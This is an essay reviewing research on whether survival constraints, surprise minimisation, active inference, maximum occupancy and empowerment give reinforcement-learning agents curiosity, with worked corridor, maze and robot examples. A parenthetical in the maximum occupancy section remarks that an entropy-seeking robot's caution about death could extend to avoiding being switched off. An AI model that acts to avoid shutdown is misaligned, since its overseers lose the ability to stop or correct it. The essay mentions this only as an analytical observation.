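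Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction. They treat movement as a side effect of regulation, since a hungry animal has to go and get food, but they don't say the same of curiosity. In their view, engineers can complement homeostatic rewards with rewards for novelty and prediction error to improve exploration.

Some environments leave the agent no choice but to search. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, gave a simulated agent three places to look for food, only one of which had any. The food moved about once every hundred steps. The agent used 0.05 units of energy per step and gained 0.12 when it ate, and it died if its energy went more than 1 unit above or below the set point. Starting from the set point, it could therefore last about 20 steps without eating. An agent that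 received only its energy level survived for long only when the food happened to stay put. Yoshida's proposed agent, which had a memory and also received its own last action as an input, survived longer and changed where it looked when the food moved. (A further agent, which received its last reward as well, soon learned to survive for the maximum of 2,000 steps.)

Here a constraint that doesn't mention information produces behavior that looks a lot like information-seeking. We could test for functional curiosity by keeping the food in one place permanently and seeing whether the agent kept checking the other two. It would have a reason to stop, because Yoshida applied a small penalty to every action except resting.

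Horibe and Yoshida (2024) are more hopeful in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*. They object that researchers usually write motives such as "novelty is good" into their agents by hand. They hypothesise that such motives could emerge in agents that only have to stay alive, provided the agents also learn how to learn. Yoshida's experiment supports part of this, since the agent acquired a searching strategy, but it has not shown that searching becomes a motive of its own.

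Need is also a poor guide when the solution is far from anything the agent can already do. Oudeyer imagines a baby who wants a box of sweets on top of kitchen furniture. If the baby just tries to get closer to the sweets, he will crawl to the foot of the furniture and reach up in vain. He will do better to forget the sweets and play, because months later he may be able to walk and push a chair around, which will put the box within reach. A baby who learned only what his current needs required could easily miss those skills.

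### Choosing among allowed behaviours

When the agent can meet its constraints without exploring, whether it explores depends on the selection rule. For example, suppose the agent lives in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with food in cell 1. At each step it moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and either choice uses 1 unit of energy. Whenever a step ends in cell 1, the agent's energy returns to 4. Between meals, its energy must stay at 1 or more.

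An agent that leaves the food can therefore spend three steps away and must be back on the fourth. It can get as far as cell 3 but not to cells 4 and 5. Exactly nine four-step loops start and end at the food:

| Moves between cells | Loops, as lists of cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1-1-1-1-1 |
| 2 | 1-2-1-1-1, 1-1-2-1-1, 1-1-1-2-1, 1-2-2-1-1, 1-1-2-2-1, 1-2-2-2-1 |
| 4 | 1-2-1-2-1, 1-2-3-2-1 |

If the selection rule is to move as little as possible, the agent stays at the food forever. If the rule is instead to pick one of the nine loops at random with equal probability, the agent leaves the food in eight cases out of nine. The constraint is the same under both rules, but the first agent looks inert and the second looks inquisitive.

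The second agent's behavior varies, but the agent does not seek novelty. Its chance of visiting cell 3 is one in nine on every loop, so after 20 loops there is about a 9% chance that it has never been there. An agent that preferred unvisited cells would go there on its first loop.

Constraints do not produce variety by default, because even a random choice needs a selection rule. "At random" can mean different things. If the agent picks each step at random from those that still let it get back by the fourth step, it reaches cell 3 with a probability of one in six. It goes right on the first step half the time, and from cell 2 it then has three choices, one of which leads to cell 3. If it instead picks at random from all the valid four-step routes, the probability is one in nine. The constraint gives no reason to prefer either method, so an engineer who chooses between them is choosing a selection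 rule.

Adding constraints can make the agent move more without making it any more curious. Suppose it also needs water, on the same terms as food, and the only water is in cell 3. Of the nine loops, only 1-2-3-2-1 is left. The agent now has to walk back and forth forever, and after the first loop it never sees anything new.

Constraints can also prevent useful exploration. Suppose the agent that needs only food doesn't know that there is more food in cell 5. It could get there in four steps, just in time to eat. But an agent that has to be sure of keeping its energy up can't go past cell 3, so it will never discover that the rest of the corridor is safe.

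Selection rules can be less crude than these. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) describes simulated foragers that minimise a combination of homeostatic error and a penalty for moving. They still plan ahead when resources are sparse, but the penalty gives them a reason to stay put when they don't need to travel.

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of choosing actions in agents with the same needs. The agents moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place, and could see only the nearest squares. They had to keep four slowly falling internal levels close to a set point. One agent learned from a single reward that combined the four needs. The other had a separate learner for each need. Each learner rated the possible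 moves by how much they would help with its own need, and the agent took the move with the highest total rating.

The single-reward agents did better the longer they spent making random moves at the start, up to 10,000 steps. The agents with separate learners did at least as well as the best single-reward agents even when only about 1% of their moves were random from the beginning.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when thirst is strong enough to decide where the agent goes, the hunger learner ends up in places it would not have chosen, and may find food there. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), a follow-up study, calls this exploration "intrinsic and emergent rather than extrinsically imposed". That seems fair, since nobody gave the agent a novelty bonus. But the agent explores because its needs compete, not because it favours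 unfamiliar places. Once all four learners know where the resources are, the same competition could keep the agent moving between familiar places.

### Novelty that the designer wrote in

A constraint can require novelty outright. Suppose we forbid the corridor agent to use any loop twice, and it picks at random from those it has left. It will reach cell 3 on its fifth loop on average, and on its ninth at the latest. Without the rule, picking at random would take nine loops on average. But once the agent has used every loop, it can no longer comply. A weaker rule, which forbids only the five loops it used most recently, would let it carry on indefinitely, but would also let it rotate among six loops and never visit cell 3.

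The agent has to keep track of its own past to follow either rule, but not to obey the energy constraint, which depends only on its current energy level. When a constraint allows or forbids a behaviour based on what the agent has done before, that is a useful sign that novelty is already part of the constraint.

Some evolutionary algorithms combine novelty with an ordinary constraint. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, such as robot controllers, and produces new ones by copying some of them with random changes. Usually the best performers get to reproduce. In novelty search, the candidates that behave most unusually do. A common way to score the novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in the population and an archive of earlier ones:

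$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the i-th most similar behaviour. The designer has to decide which features of behaviour count towards the distance.

In *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, Lehman and Stanley (2010) added a minimal criterion to this method. They argue that natural evolution finds many ways to meet the same basic requirements, survival and reproduction, rather than pushing every species towards one best design. Their algorithm therefore lets candidates reproduce only if they meet a fixed requirement. The candidates that meet it form the feasible set, and the algorithm selects among them by novelty.

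*Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) used novelty search to evolve houses for a game modelled on *The Sims*, with and without a minimum fitness. This constraint cut the number of novel houses by about two-thirds, from an average of 181 with no minimum to about 62 with a minimum of 0.1 or 0.2. But it improved their quality. The average fitness of the population rose slowly over the generations when there was a minimum, while without one it fell early on and stayed low, at 0.033.

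The requirement can also become stricter during the search. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a version in which the minimum fitness starts at the lowest possible score, so every candidate qualifies, and can only go up. The designer then doesn't have to guess a suitable minimum in advance, and the search doesn't spend most of its effort on behaviour that is new but useless, though the novelty still comes from the same source.

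*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) poses a more serious challenge, since it dropped the novelty score. Mazes and the agents that navigated them evolved together, subject to a minimal criterion. The algorithm had no archive of past behaviour and no measure of how behaviours differed. A single run still produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes and agents that could solve them.

This is probably the best case for getting novelty out of constraints alone, but it depends on random mutation. In the corridor, random choices soon repeat because there are only nine loops. There are far more possible mazes, so a random change will often produce one that has never existed. The minimal criterion then removes the failures. So a system can keep producing new things without looking for them, at least when it has enough possibilities to draw on. The variety is in the population, though, and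 an agent that solves one of the mazes need not prefer unfamiliar ones.

### Turning a constraint into a reward

All of this relies on a distinction between constraints and rewards, and mathematicians can often turn one into the other. Suppose the corridor agent prefers to move as little as possible but also has to keep its choice of loops unpredictable. Specifically, the entropy of that choice must be at least 3.06 bits. (The maximum for nine loops is about 3.17 bits, when all are equally likely.) Let $p_i$ be the probability of loop i and $m_i$ the number of moves in it. Lagrange's method replaces the entropy requirement with a price, λ, and the agent then maximises

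$$-\sum_i p_i m_i + \lambda\,\big(H(p) - H_{\min}\big)$$

The minimum $H_{\min}$ is a fixed number, so it doesn't affect which probabilities are best. The remaining terms are a penalty of 1 for each move and a bonus of λ for each bit of entropy. The best probabilities are proportional to $2^{-m_i/\lambda}$, and λ = 2 gives an entropy of 3.06 bits.

With λ = 2, the loop with no moves has a weight of 1, each loop with two moves 1/2, and each loop with four moves 1/4. The weights add up to 1 + 6 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 4.5, so the agent stays at the food 22% of the time, makes two moves 67% of the time and makes four moves 11% of the time. An agent with no entropy requirement would choose exactly the same probabilities if it got a bonus worth two moves for every bit of entropy, so you couldn't tell the two agents apart by watching them in this corridor.

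The two agents respond differently if every move becomes twice as unpleasant. The agent with the bonus will move less and stay at the food 38% of the time. The agent with the requirement will still stay there 22% of the time, because that is still the least unpleasant way to reach the required 3.06 bits, but its multiplier λ will double.

The requirement and the bonus differ more when an agent already varies its behaviour enough for some other reason. The requirement then has no effect, while a bonus would still encourage more variety. They also differ in the corridor with water in cell 3, where the agent has only one loop available and the entropy is zero whatever it does. The requirement would be impossible to meet there, but an agent with a bonus would just not receive it.

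The trade-off also depends on the agent's preference for moving less. If we remove that preference, the agent can be as unpredictable as it likes without giving anything up. Any sufficiently spread-out set of probabilities then meets the requirement, and we again have a feasible set with nothing to select from it.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, uses the connection between entropy and constraints to unify several theories of motivation. These include the maximum occupancy principle and empowerment, in which an agent tries to maximise its control over as wide a range of future observations as possible. Kiefer treats both as ways of maximising entropy under constraints and sees curiosity as one result of doing so. If this account is right, constraints are important in shaping curiosity, but the push towards variety comes from maximising entropy,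 and the constraints limit how the agent can do it.

What an engineer constrains or rewards therefore matters more than the choice between a constraint and a reward. Lagrange's method turned a minimum entropy into a bonus for entropy. Applied to the house robot, it would turn a minimum battery charge into a bonus for charge, and the robot would have a reason to enter an unfamiliar room only if doing so might help keep its battery full.

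## Avoiding surprise and seeking information

A requirement to keep a battery charged gives a robot little reason to find things out. Neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, a theory of living systems, starts from the broader requirement that a creature must stay in the kinds of states it expects to be in if it is to survive. A fish expects to be in water in the sense that fish normally live there. Out of water, it is in a surprising state and will soon die.

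Some supporters of the principle argue that a creature that only avoids surprise, defined as surprisal (−ln p), will also explore. This seems odd at first, because prediction-error agents explore by seeking out surprisal.

### The dark room

You could avoid surprise by sitting in a dark, silent room, where nothing would happen and you could predict everything you were about to see and hear. The dark-room problem is to explain why most animals do not live like this. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents a debate about it between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

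Friston replies that things are surprising only relative to a model. He uses "model" broadly, to include a creature's body and whatever evolution has built into it. The signals in a dark room have a low entropy, H(s), because they hardly vary. But a creature has to keep down H(s|m), its average surprise given its model m. People expect meals, light and company, so a dark room would soon surprise them. Friston counts cave-dwelling animals as support for his view, since evolution has fitted them to expect the dark.

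Thornton sees a dilemma for the theory. If it places no limits on what a creature can expect, any behaviour avoids surprise under some set of expectations, and the theory is true by definition. If a creature's expectations come only from how often it has met each sensation, the dark room is again the best place for it.

He imagines four camera robots at a football match. All of them minimise surprise, and each sees a pink blob. One expects solid objects with crisp edges, so it moves about to sharpen the blob and crashes into a barrier. Another expects blobs and does nothing. A third expects texture and wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth has information about football, recognises the blob as an elephant on the pitch, and flees. The robot that finds the flag might look curious, but it is only getting away from plain surfaces.

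Friston answers that natural selection, or a designer, would pick the robot with the lowest free energy for its environment. Clark agrees that selection narrows the options but doubts that an environment has a single best inhabitant, since many species live in the same wood in different ways.

Friston's reply explains why people leave dark rooms, but it is less clear that it explains why they explore. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) treats that as a separate question. Suppose the house robot expects to be in the kitchen 40% of the time and in the study, hall and bathroom 20% each. If it divides its time in these proportions, its average surprise is 1.33 nats. If it never leaves the kitchen, the average is only −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92 nats. So even a robot that expects to move around can avoid more surprise by staying in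 its most likely room.

One solution is to give the robot expectations about sequences, for example that after an hour in the kitchen it will be somewhere else. Friston says that a creature's model must include wandering, because the world it has adapted to keeps changing. But then the wandering comes from the expectations, and we have to explain how the robot got them.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues take another route. Their agent minimises the divergence between the outcomes it is likely to get, p, and the outcomes it desires, m:

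$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, m) = \underbrace{-\sum_i p_i \ln m_i}_{\text{average surprise}} - \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{entropy}}$$

The entropy term changes the result. The robot that stays in the kitchen still scores 0.92, but the one that divides its time as expected now scores 1.33 − 1.33 = 0, which is the best possible score. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that this is why we like variety in chocolate bars more than in cars. The less the options differ in value, the more the entropy term matters. (Moreno-Bote and colleagues likewise treat the free energy principle as entropy maximisation with a penalty for straying from a target.)

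The entropy term makes the robot's behavior varied but not yet curious, because the robot would keep spending a fifth of its time in the bathroom no matter how well it knew the room.

### Avoiding surprise in an unstable world

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested what surprise avoidance can do without any built-in expectations. (The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning".) Their agent fits a probability model to the states it has seen so far in an episode, and its reward for each new state is

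$$r_t = \ln p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

where $\theta_{t-1}$ stands for the model's settings just before the new state arrives. If the house robot has been to the kitchen nine times and the study once, a simple tally gives it −0.11 for the kitchen and −2.30 for the study. A count bonus would favour the study.

Berseth and colleagues put this agent in worlds where keeping things predictable takes skill, and it learned those skills even though an agent that avoids surprise seems certain to end up in a dark room. In *Tetris*, blocks keep falling and fill the board unless the player clears rows. The agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped dying, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for dying. In two scenarios based on the shooting game *Doom*, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid that started each episode sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at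 the edge.

Agents that sought novelty did badly in these environments. In *Tetris*, they built more and more distinct patterns of blocks while their scores fell, and in the cliff environment, they jumped off the cliff.

Clearing rows and bracing at the edge are emergent behaviors, but they depend on the world disrupting the agent. Berseth and colleagues call such worlds unstable, and write that in a static one their agent "may trivially find low entropy policies". To measure the difference, they compared how varied the states were for their agent, a novelty-seeker and an agent that acted at random. In *Tetris*, surprise avoidance lowered the entropy of the states by 11.9 compared with random play, while novelty-seeking raised it by only 1.5. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, surprise avoidance lowered it by only 2.9 and novelty-seeking raised it by 17.2. Random play in *Berzerk* is already fairly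 monotonous, so an agent can avoid surprise there without learning much. They expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

An agent that avoids surprise may still have reason to try something unfamiliar. *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020) gives the example of an agent exposed to changing weather. Building a shelter takes the agent through states it has never seen, but once it is inside, every day is much the same.

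The closest result to information-seeking came from a maze called HauntedHouse, where enemies chase the agent and it can escape to a safe room through doors that move between episodes. The trained agent searched for the doors, accepting more surprise early on in return for much less later. But it reached the safe room only after the researchers supplemented surprise avoidance with a count-based bonus for exploring. The search was also only a means of reaching the safe room. That room is in effect a dark room, and an agent that has reached it has no reason to leave.

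Berseth and colleagues also showed that a designer can steer such an agent by setting its expectations. When they started the agent's *Tetris* model with an image of a checkerboard, the agent stacked the blocks in a similar pattern, so the expectation served as a goal.

### How active inference works

Active inference applies the free energy principle to perception and action. An active inference agent has a model that gives the probability of each hidden state of the world, x, and of each observation, o, that the state might produce. When the agent observes something, it adjusts its beliefs Q(x) to make a quantity called variational free energy as small as possible:

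$$F = D_{KL}\big[Q(x)\,\|\,p(x|o)\big] - \ln p(o)$$

The first term measures how far the agent's beliefs are from the ones that Bayes' rule would give. It is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise, −ln p(o). The agent can lower F as far as the surprise by improving its beliefs, but it has to act to get less surprising observations.

To choose actions, the agent also needs preferences. The designer supplies them as a probability distribution $\tilde p(o)$, which gives a high probability to the observations that the agent should seek. The agent then works out what each possible plan π would probably lead it to observe and believe, and calculates the plan's expected free energy:

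$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{expected log preference}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}[Q(x|o)\,\|\,Q(x|\pi)]\big]}_{\text{expected information gain}}$$

Here Q(x|π) is what the agent would believe before the observation, and Q(x|o) is what it would believe afterwards. Low values are better, so the agent favours plans that lead to preferred observations and plans that teach it something.

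Suppose the agent is at the junction of a T-shaped maze. One arm holds food, and the agent considers each arm equally likely to be the right one. The arms are one-way, so if it chooses the wrong one, it will be stuck there without food. A cue near the junction points to the correct arm. The agent's preferences give a probability of 0.69 to getting food, 0.30 to an uneventful moment and 0.01 to being stuck, and it has no preference about which way the cue points.

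Before it reads the cue, the agent's uncertainty about the food is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Afterwards it is zero, so the cue is worth 0.69 nats. Entering an arm would also reveal where the food is, but at the risk of getting stuck. Looking one move ahead, the agent gets these scores:

| Next move | −(expected log preference) | Expected information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the junction | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
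| Read the cue | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Enter either arm | 2.49 | 0.69 | 1.79 |

In the simplest version, the agent chooses each move with a probability proportional to $e^{-G}$, so it reads the cue 49% of the time, waits 24% of the time and enters each arm 13% of the time. A designer can make it choose the best move more consistently by multiplying G by a larger number. After the agent has read the cue, entering the correct arm scores 0.37. Reading the cue again scores 1.20 because it would provide no new information.

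*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* argues that expected free energy solves the dark-room problem because people do not expect to spend long in the dark, though a bat might. This explanation relies on preferences. In this maze, preferences alone would give the agent no reason to read the cue rather than wait, so it reads the cue because of the information term.

The information term still guides the agent when there is no food. Kiefer points out that if every outcome is equally acceptable, minimising G just means maximising information gain. The agent would therefore still check the cue. This behaviour is functional curiosity, and unlike a reward for surprise, information gain does not draw the agent to pure noise.

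### Where the information term comes from

So an agent that minimises G is curious. But trying to avoid surprise may not be enough to make an agent curious, because G might include something beyond that.

The usual argument for G is that an agent that minimises free energy must also expect to minimise it in the future. It does not know what it will observe, so it has to average over the possibilities. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that this doesn't settle which quantity to average. They take the ordinary formula for free energy, apply it to a future observation, and call the result the free energy of the future (FEF). It looks very similar to G:

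$$\text{FEF} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(x|o) - \ln \tilde p(o,x)\big]$$
$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(x|\pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,x)\big]$$

In both, $\tilde p(o,x)$ is the agent's model of the world, tilted towards what it prefers. The only difference is that FEF uses the agent's beliefs after the observation and G uses its beliefs before. On average, ln Q(x|o) exceeds ln Q(x|π) by exactly the information gain, so

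$$G = \text{FEF} - \text{information gain}$$

Millidge and colleagues conclude that the expected free energy (G) contains the information term "by construction". When they split the free energy of the future (FEF) into its parts, one of them penalizes information gain.

The identity behind the noisy-television problem helps explain this. Expected surprise is the sum of information gain and irreducible noise. If you learn something from an observation, you could not have fully predicted it, so an agent that only minimises surprise has a reason not to look. In the maze, the agent can't predict which way the cue will point. If we count that as surprise, reading the cue scores 1.20 + 0.69 ≈ 1.90, compared with 1.20 for waiting. The agent therefore stays at the junction, just as it would stay in a dark room.

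Millidge and colleagues do not object to using G, and they leave open which quantity the free energy principle requires. They note that their analysis covers only models in which time moves in steps, and that the continuous-time version of the theory might link the principle to G.

They suggest replacing G with the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it prefers. If the agent's inferences are accurate, this works out as

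$$\text{divergence} = G - \text{irreducible noise}$$

It therefore includes the same information term, and unlike G it becomes ordinary free energy once the agent has made its observation. But subtracting noise gives the agent a reason to seek it. The agent could get stuck watching a noisy television unless its preferences penalized static.

A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021), shows more generally that objectives that make preferred observations as likely as possible discourage information gain, whereas those that match a whole distribution of preferred observations encourage it, because they require the agent's future observations to be varied. Schwartenbeck and colleagues' divergence is of the second kind, so their agent explores because its objective requires variety, which goes beyond avoiding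 surprise.

Defenders of active inference have replied in several ways. Kiefer argues that G gives the agent its initial belief about which plans it will follow, and that F is part of the inference that revises this belief. This explains how G and F fit together, but an agent could start with a different belief about its plans.

*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) justifies G by what it achieves. G combines Bayesian decision theory, which covers how an agent can get what it prefers, with the theory of optimal experimental design, which covers how to choose the most informative observations. This is a good reason to build an agent that minimises G, but accepting it also means conceding a good deal to the critics, because experimental design treats information as something to pursue from the start.

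*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) gives the most direct reply. It proves that an agent can plan with G by minimising ordinary variational free energy, as long as its model includes extra "epistemic priors". One of these makes the agent expect observations that will change its beliefs about the world. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), which sums up the approach as "we keep the objective and change the model", extends it to agents that are still learning how their world works.

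This shows that curiosity is compatible with minimising free energy, but not that it follows from it. Nuijten and colleagues say that they constructed the priors to produce G. The priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs that inference produces, whereas a prior normally describes what an agent believes before any inference. The proof moves a term from one part of the problem to another, as a Lagrange multiplier does, but the designer still has to supply that term.

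In the experiments, whether agents sought information depended on the priors. In a T-shaped maze with a cue, agents with the priors read the cue in all 200 episodes and always found the reward. Agents without them never read the cue and chose the correct arm about half the time.

In a harder maze with random transitions, a standard agent that minimised G read the cue in only 66% of episodes, even though G includes the information term. The agent compared fixed sequences of actions, so it could not account for its ability to choose later actions based on the cue. Agents with the new priors planned what to do in each state they might reach, and they read the cue in every episode.

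The last test was a grid world where the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the squares around it. The priors made no difference to the success rate, which was 89% both for agents with them and for agents without them that had a correction to stop them from counting on good luck. The agents could see the key and the door as they moved around, so they got the information they needed without having to value it for its own sake.

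## Keeping options open under survival limits

The house robot's battery instruction doesn't specify what the robot does while it has charge. Under the maximum occupancy principle, the robot acts to make its future behaviour as varied as possible, without any reward for tasks, novelty or information. It looks after its battery because it can't do anything without charge. This principle is probably the best candidate for exploration without a task reward, since simulated agents that follow it roam widely and still find food when they need it.

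### Putting a value on variety

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state s as the total entropy an agent can expect from there onwards, with a discount on the future:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[h_0 + \gamma h_1 + \gamma^2 h_2 + \dots\big], \quad \text{where } h_t = \alpha\,H(\text{action}_t) + \beta\,H(\text{result}_t)$$

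The first entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is. The second measures how unpredictable the result of that action is, and it is zero when every action has only one possible outcome. The weights α and β set the importance of each. Most of the experiments use α = 1 and β = 0, so only the first entropy counts.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also prove that entropy is the only measure of variety that meets a few simple conditions. Suppose an agent gains an amount C(p) by following a path that had probability p. The gain should be larger for less probable paths, change smoothly with p, and equal the sum of the gains from each step. If a path consists of a step with probability 1/2 and then a step with probability 1/3, C(1/6) should equal C(1/2) + C(1/3). Only C(p) = −k ln p, where k is a positive constant, meets these conditions, and its average over paths is entropy.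 The proof justifies using entropy to measure variety, but it is not evidence that animals maximise it.

With β = 0 and certain outcomes, the best policy has a simple form. Let $V'_a$ be the value of the state that action a leads to. The agent chooses its probabilities $\pi_a$ to maximise

$$-\sum_a \pi_a \ln \pi_a + \gamma \sum_a \pi_a V'_a$$

and the best choice is $\pi_a = e^{\gamma V'_a}/Z$, where Z is the sum of $e^{\gamma V'_a}$ over all the actions. The agent therefore takes every available action some of the time, but favours those that lead to valuable states. If we put these probabilities back into the expression, the terms containing $V'_a$ cancel and leave ln Z:

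$$V = \ln \sum_a e^{\gamma V'_a}$$

Without a discount, and over a fixed number of steps, $e^V$ is the number of routes open to the agent. The corridor agent had nine four-step loops that kept it fed. If we rule out all other routes, $e^V$ is 9 at the start. Five of the nine loops begin with a step to the right, so the agent steps right with probability 5/9, and it uses all nine loops equally often. The principle therefore gives the agent a rule for selecting among the loops, which the energy constraint did not.

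### Caution without a reward for living

A dead agent can only stay dead, so its behaviour has no entropy and being dead has a value of 0. The formula includes no reward for being alive, but the agent can still learn to be careful.

Take γ = 0.9, and suppose that at every step the agent has two actions. One leaves it alive and in the same situation, and the other kills it. Then

$$V = \ln\big(e^{0.9V} + e^0\big)$$

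which gives V ≈ 1.80. The agent chooses death with a probability of $e^0/e^{1.80}$, or about 16.5%, so it lasts about six steps on average.

This agent is reckless because it has nothing else to vary, so it can get entropy only by risking death. If it always took the safe action, its behaviour would be completely predictable, and its life would have a value of 0, the same as death.

Now give it a second safe action. The equation becomes

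$$V = \ln\big(2e^{0.9V} + 1\big)$$

and V rises to about 6.94. The agent now chooses death only about 0.1% of the time and lasts about a thousand steps. An agent that picked among the three actions at random would die a third of the time.

| Safe actions | Value of being alive | Chance of choosing death at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 6.94 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 10.99 | 0.002% |

Caution also depends on foresight. With two safe actions and γ = 0.5, the agent chooses death 17% of the time, because it puts too little weight on the choices it would lose. (An off switch would end a robot's choices too, so the same caution could extend to being switched off.)

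The way we measure variety matters as well. Engineers often reward an agent for acting close to uniformly at random among whatever actions it has. This amounts to subtracting the logarithm of the number of actions from the entropy, so a state with many options is no better than a state with few. In the example with two safe actions, the equation becomes

$$V = \ln\Big(\tfrac{2}{3}e^{0.9V} + \tfrac{1}{3}\Big)$$

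and its solution is V = 0. The agent then chooses each action a third of the time, including the fatal one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove the general result, that such an agent wanders at random whether or not anything can kill it.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that avoiding death for the sake of variety differs from avoiding it because of an infinite penalty. They say a penalty would make the agent stay as far from danger as possible and behave predictably, while the principle lets it do anything safe. However, that agent would be predictable because it has no bonus for entropy, not because of the penalty. An agent with both the penalty and the bonus would vary its behaviour among the safe actions and never choose the fatal one, whereas the agent in the calculation occasionally does.

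### From four rooms to a walking ant

The first experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues resembles the house robot's situation. A simulated agent lived in four connected rooms, each a 5 × 5 grid with food in a corner. It could move in eight directions or stay put, used one unit of energy per step, could store up to 100 units, and died when it ran out. The researchers set β to 0, so the agent's objective depended only on the variety of its actions.

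Over 50,000 steps, the agent stocked up on energy and travelled through all four rooms. It reached every square unless the food provided very little energy. When its energy was low, it went to the food with hardly any variation. An agent that acted purely at random starved before it had seen much of the house.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested an agent rewarded for staying alive, with a tiny bonus for reaching food. It spent most of its time near one food source. To vary its behavior, they made it act at random 45% of the time, the highest rate at which it still lived as long as the entropy-seeking agent. It still did not usually visit the whole house, because brief random detours rarely add up to a long trip.

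A similar difference appeared when the agent was a mouse chased by a cat. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle, then ran to the food. The entropy-seeking mouse went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise about 90% of the time. When the entropy-seeking mouse was close to starving, it risked capture to reach the food.

In another simulation, the agent pushed a cart with a pole hinged to the top. It "died" if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The agent rewarded for survival kept the pole almost upright, as far from danger as possible. The entropy-seeking agent let it swing from side to side and used much more of the track.

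Turning on the second entropy term, by making β positive, changes what attracts the agent. In one version of the four rooms, every move in one room led to a random neighbouring square. These agents could get stuck there, as they might in front of a noisy television, but more farsighted ones spent less time in the room because they couldn't reliably reach food from it.

The same term produced what Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call a basic form of altruism. An agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time with β = 0 and almost always with β = 1. But the pet's position was part of the agent's own state, so letting it roam made that state less predictable, and the agent would have had the same reason to release a ball that bounced at random.

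A simulated four-legged robot called the Ant, which is much harder to control than a dot on a grid, learned to stand, walk, jump and spin with entropy as its only reward. An agent rewarded for staying alive spent long periods hardly moving. When the researchers added food and a limited energy supply, the entropy-seeking Ant walked straight to the food, then wandered off in various directions after eating.

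Moreno-Bote and colleagues also compare the entropy-seeking Ant with one rewarded for moving to the right. The rewarded Ant learned only to run to the right, while the entropy-seeking Ant rotated, walked, jumped and turned. This is weaker evidence, since the reward was for moving right. The Ant rewarded for survival is a fairer comparison because its reward did not specify how it should move.

*Emergent Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle* goes further, describing such agents as "inherently curious" and reporting that objects attracted them, both as things to play with and as tools for reaching more space. But an object can attract an agent because it offers more things to do, even if the agent already knows all about it. In the grid-world experiments of 2024, the agents knew from the start exactly what every action could lead to, so they had nothing to find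 out as they toured the rooms. Even when there is something to learn, an agent that varies its behaviour need not favour learning. In an example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), an agent with both entropy terms picks a source of noise twice as often as an informative message.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues acknowledge that a gambler who followed the principle could get stuck at a giant roulette table forever, because there would always be so many possible bets. The house robot could have the same problem with a panel of buttons. With γ = 0.9, a place where it always has five actions is worth ln 5 / 0.1 ≈ 16.1, and a panel where it always has 50 is worth about 39.1, so it would prefer the panel even if none of the buttons did anything.

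### Having options and using them

Empowerment avoids the problem of the useless buttons by counting what an agent can bring about. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005. For an agent in state s that is about to take n actions, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, O_n)$$

where $O_n$ is what the agent will observe after the last action. The mutual information, I, measures how much the actions reveal about that observation, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions. We can also write the mutual information as the entropy of the observation minus the entropy that remains once we know the actions. Random static therefore adds nothing, because it stays just as unpredictable whatever the agent does.

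*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that, without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can produce. Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor can see which cell it is in and looks two steps ahead. From cell 1 it can reach three cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. From cell 3 it can reach all five, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Adding fifty buttons that do nothing would not change either figure.

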